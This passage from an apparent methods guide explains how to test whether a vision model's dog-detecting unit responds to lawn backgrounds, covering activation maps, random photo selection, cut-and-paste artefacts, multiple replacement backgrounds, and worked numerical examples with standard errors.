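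Where the researcher measures the activation also matters. If a channel's average activation rises when the lawn is present, the neurons over the dog's face may be responding more strongly, or other neurons may be responding to the grass. A map of the channel's activations can show which is happening. In the first case, the lawn influences the response to the face. In the second, the channel responds to the face and the grass in separate places, and the optimised image may have shown only the one that produces the stronger response.

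The researcher should choose photographs of dogs on lawns at random rather than take them all from the top of the unit's ranking. If lawns affect the unit, the top photographs will tend to contain unusually effective lawns, and replacing those lawns will overstate the effect of an ordinary one. The researcher can test the top photographs separately to find out what produces the highest activations.

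The researcher also has to decide where the object ends. For a unit that detects dog snouts, the surroundings include the rest of the dog as well as the lawn. If both are replaced at once and the activation falls, the cause may be the missing ears rather than the lawn. It is safer to change only the lawn first, and then test the rest of the dog separately.

### Artefacts of cutting and filling

Editing a photograph can change a unit's activation for reasons unrelated to the background. A program that cuts out a dog may leave a fringe of grass around its fur or remove the tips of its ears. The pasted dog may have a hard outline, or its lighting may not match the new scene. Removing the dog from the lawn is harder, because something has to fill the hole. Filling it with grey leaves a dog-shaped silhouette, which could activate a dog unit by itself. A generative model can fill it with more grass,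 but may leave a shadow or draw part of another animal.

To measure the effect of the editing itself, the researcher can cut out the dog and paste it back onto its own lawn, after filling the hole in the same way as for the other images. Pasting the dog onto other lawns then shows how much the particular lawn matters. Suppose the original photograph gives an activation of 10, the dog pasted back gives 9, the dog on other lawns gives 8.8, and the dog on unrelated backgrounds gives 6. Of the total fall of 4, the editing accounts for 1, the particular lawn for 0.2, and the absence of any lawn for the remaining 2.8. Comparing only the original photograph with the unrelated backgrounds would overestimate the effect of having a lawn by more than 40 per cent.

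For the images without a dog, photographs of empty lawns avoid the filling problem. They may differ from the original lawns in camera angle or lighting, so both empty lawns and filled photographs are worth using. If the two give different results, the filling may be the cause. Pictures edited with a generative model, as in DiG-IN, have smoother transitions but can change the light and colour of the whole scene.

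The test needs several replacement backgrounds, because no background is neutral. Suppose the unit's activation is 10 when the dog is on its lawn, but 7 on a road, 6 in a kitchen, 6 on a carpet, 2 on snow and 9 on a beach. With snow as the only replacement, the lawn seems to add 8, but with the beach it seems to add only 1. The average over all five replacements is 6, so the estimated effect is 4. The standard error of that average is about 1.1, and it would be about 0.4 with 50 backgrounds that varied equally.

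The individual results should be kept too, because snow may suppress the unit while the beach may drive it almost as much as the lawn does. If the beach alone gives an activation of 3 and the other backgrounds alone give 0, the beach probably adds some activation of its own. The test should also include different lawns, since a unit might respond to long dry grass but not to a mown lawn.

Photographs can show that an effect is small, but they can't prove that it is exactly zero. Suppose the lawn raises the activation by 0.1 on average across 100 dogs, with a standard error of 0.1. The average effect is then probably below about 0.3, or 5 per cent of the 6 that the dog adds on unrelated backgrounds. The researcher should still look at the result for each dog, because the average could hide a few dogs for which the lawn adds 3.
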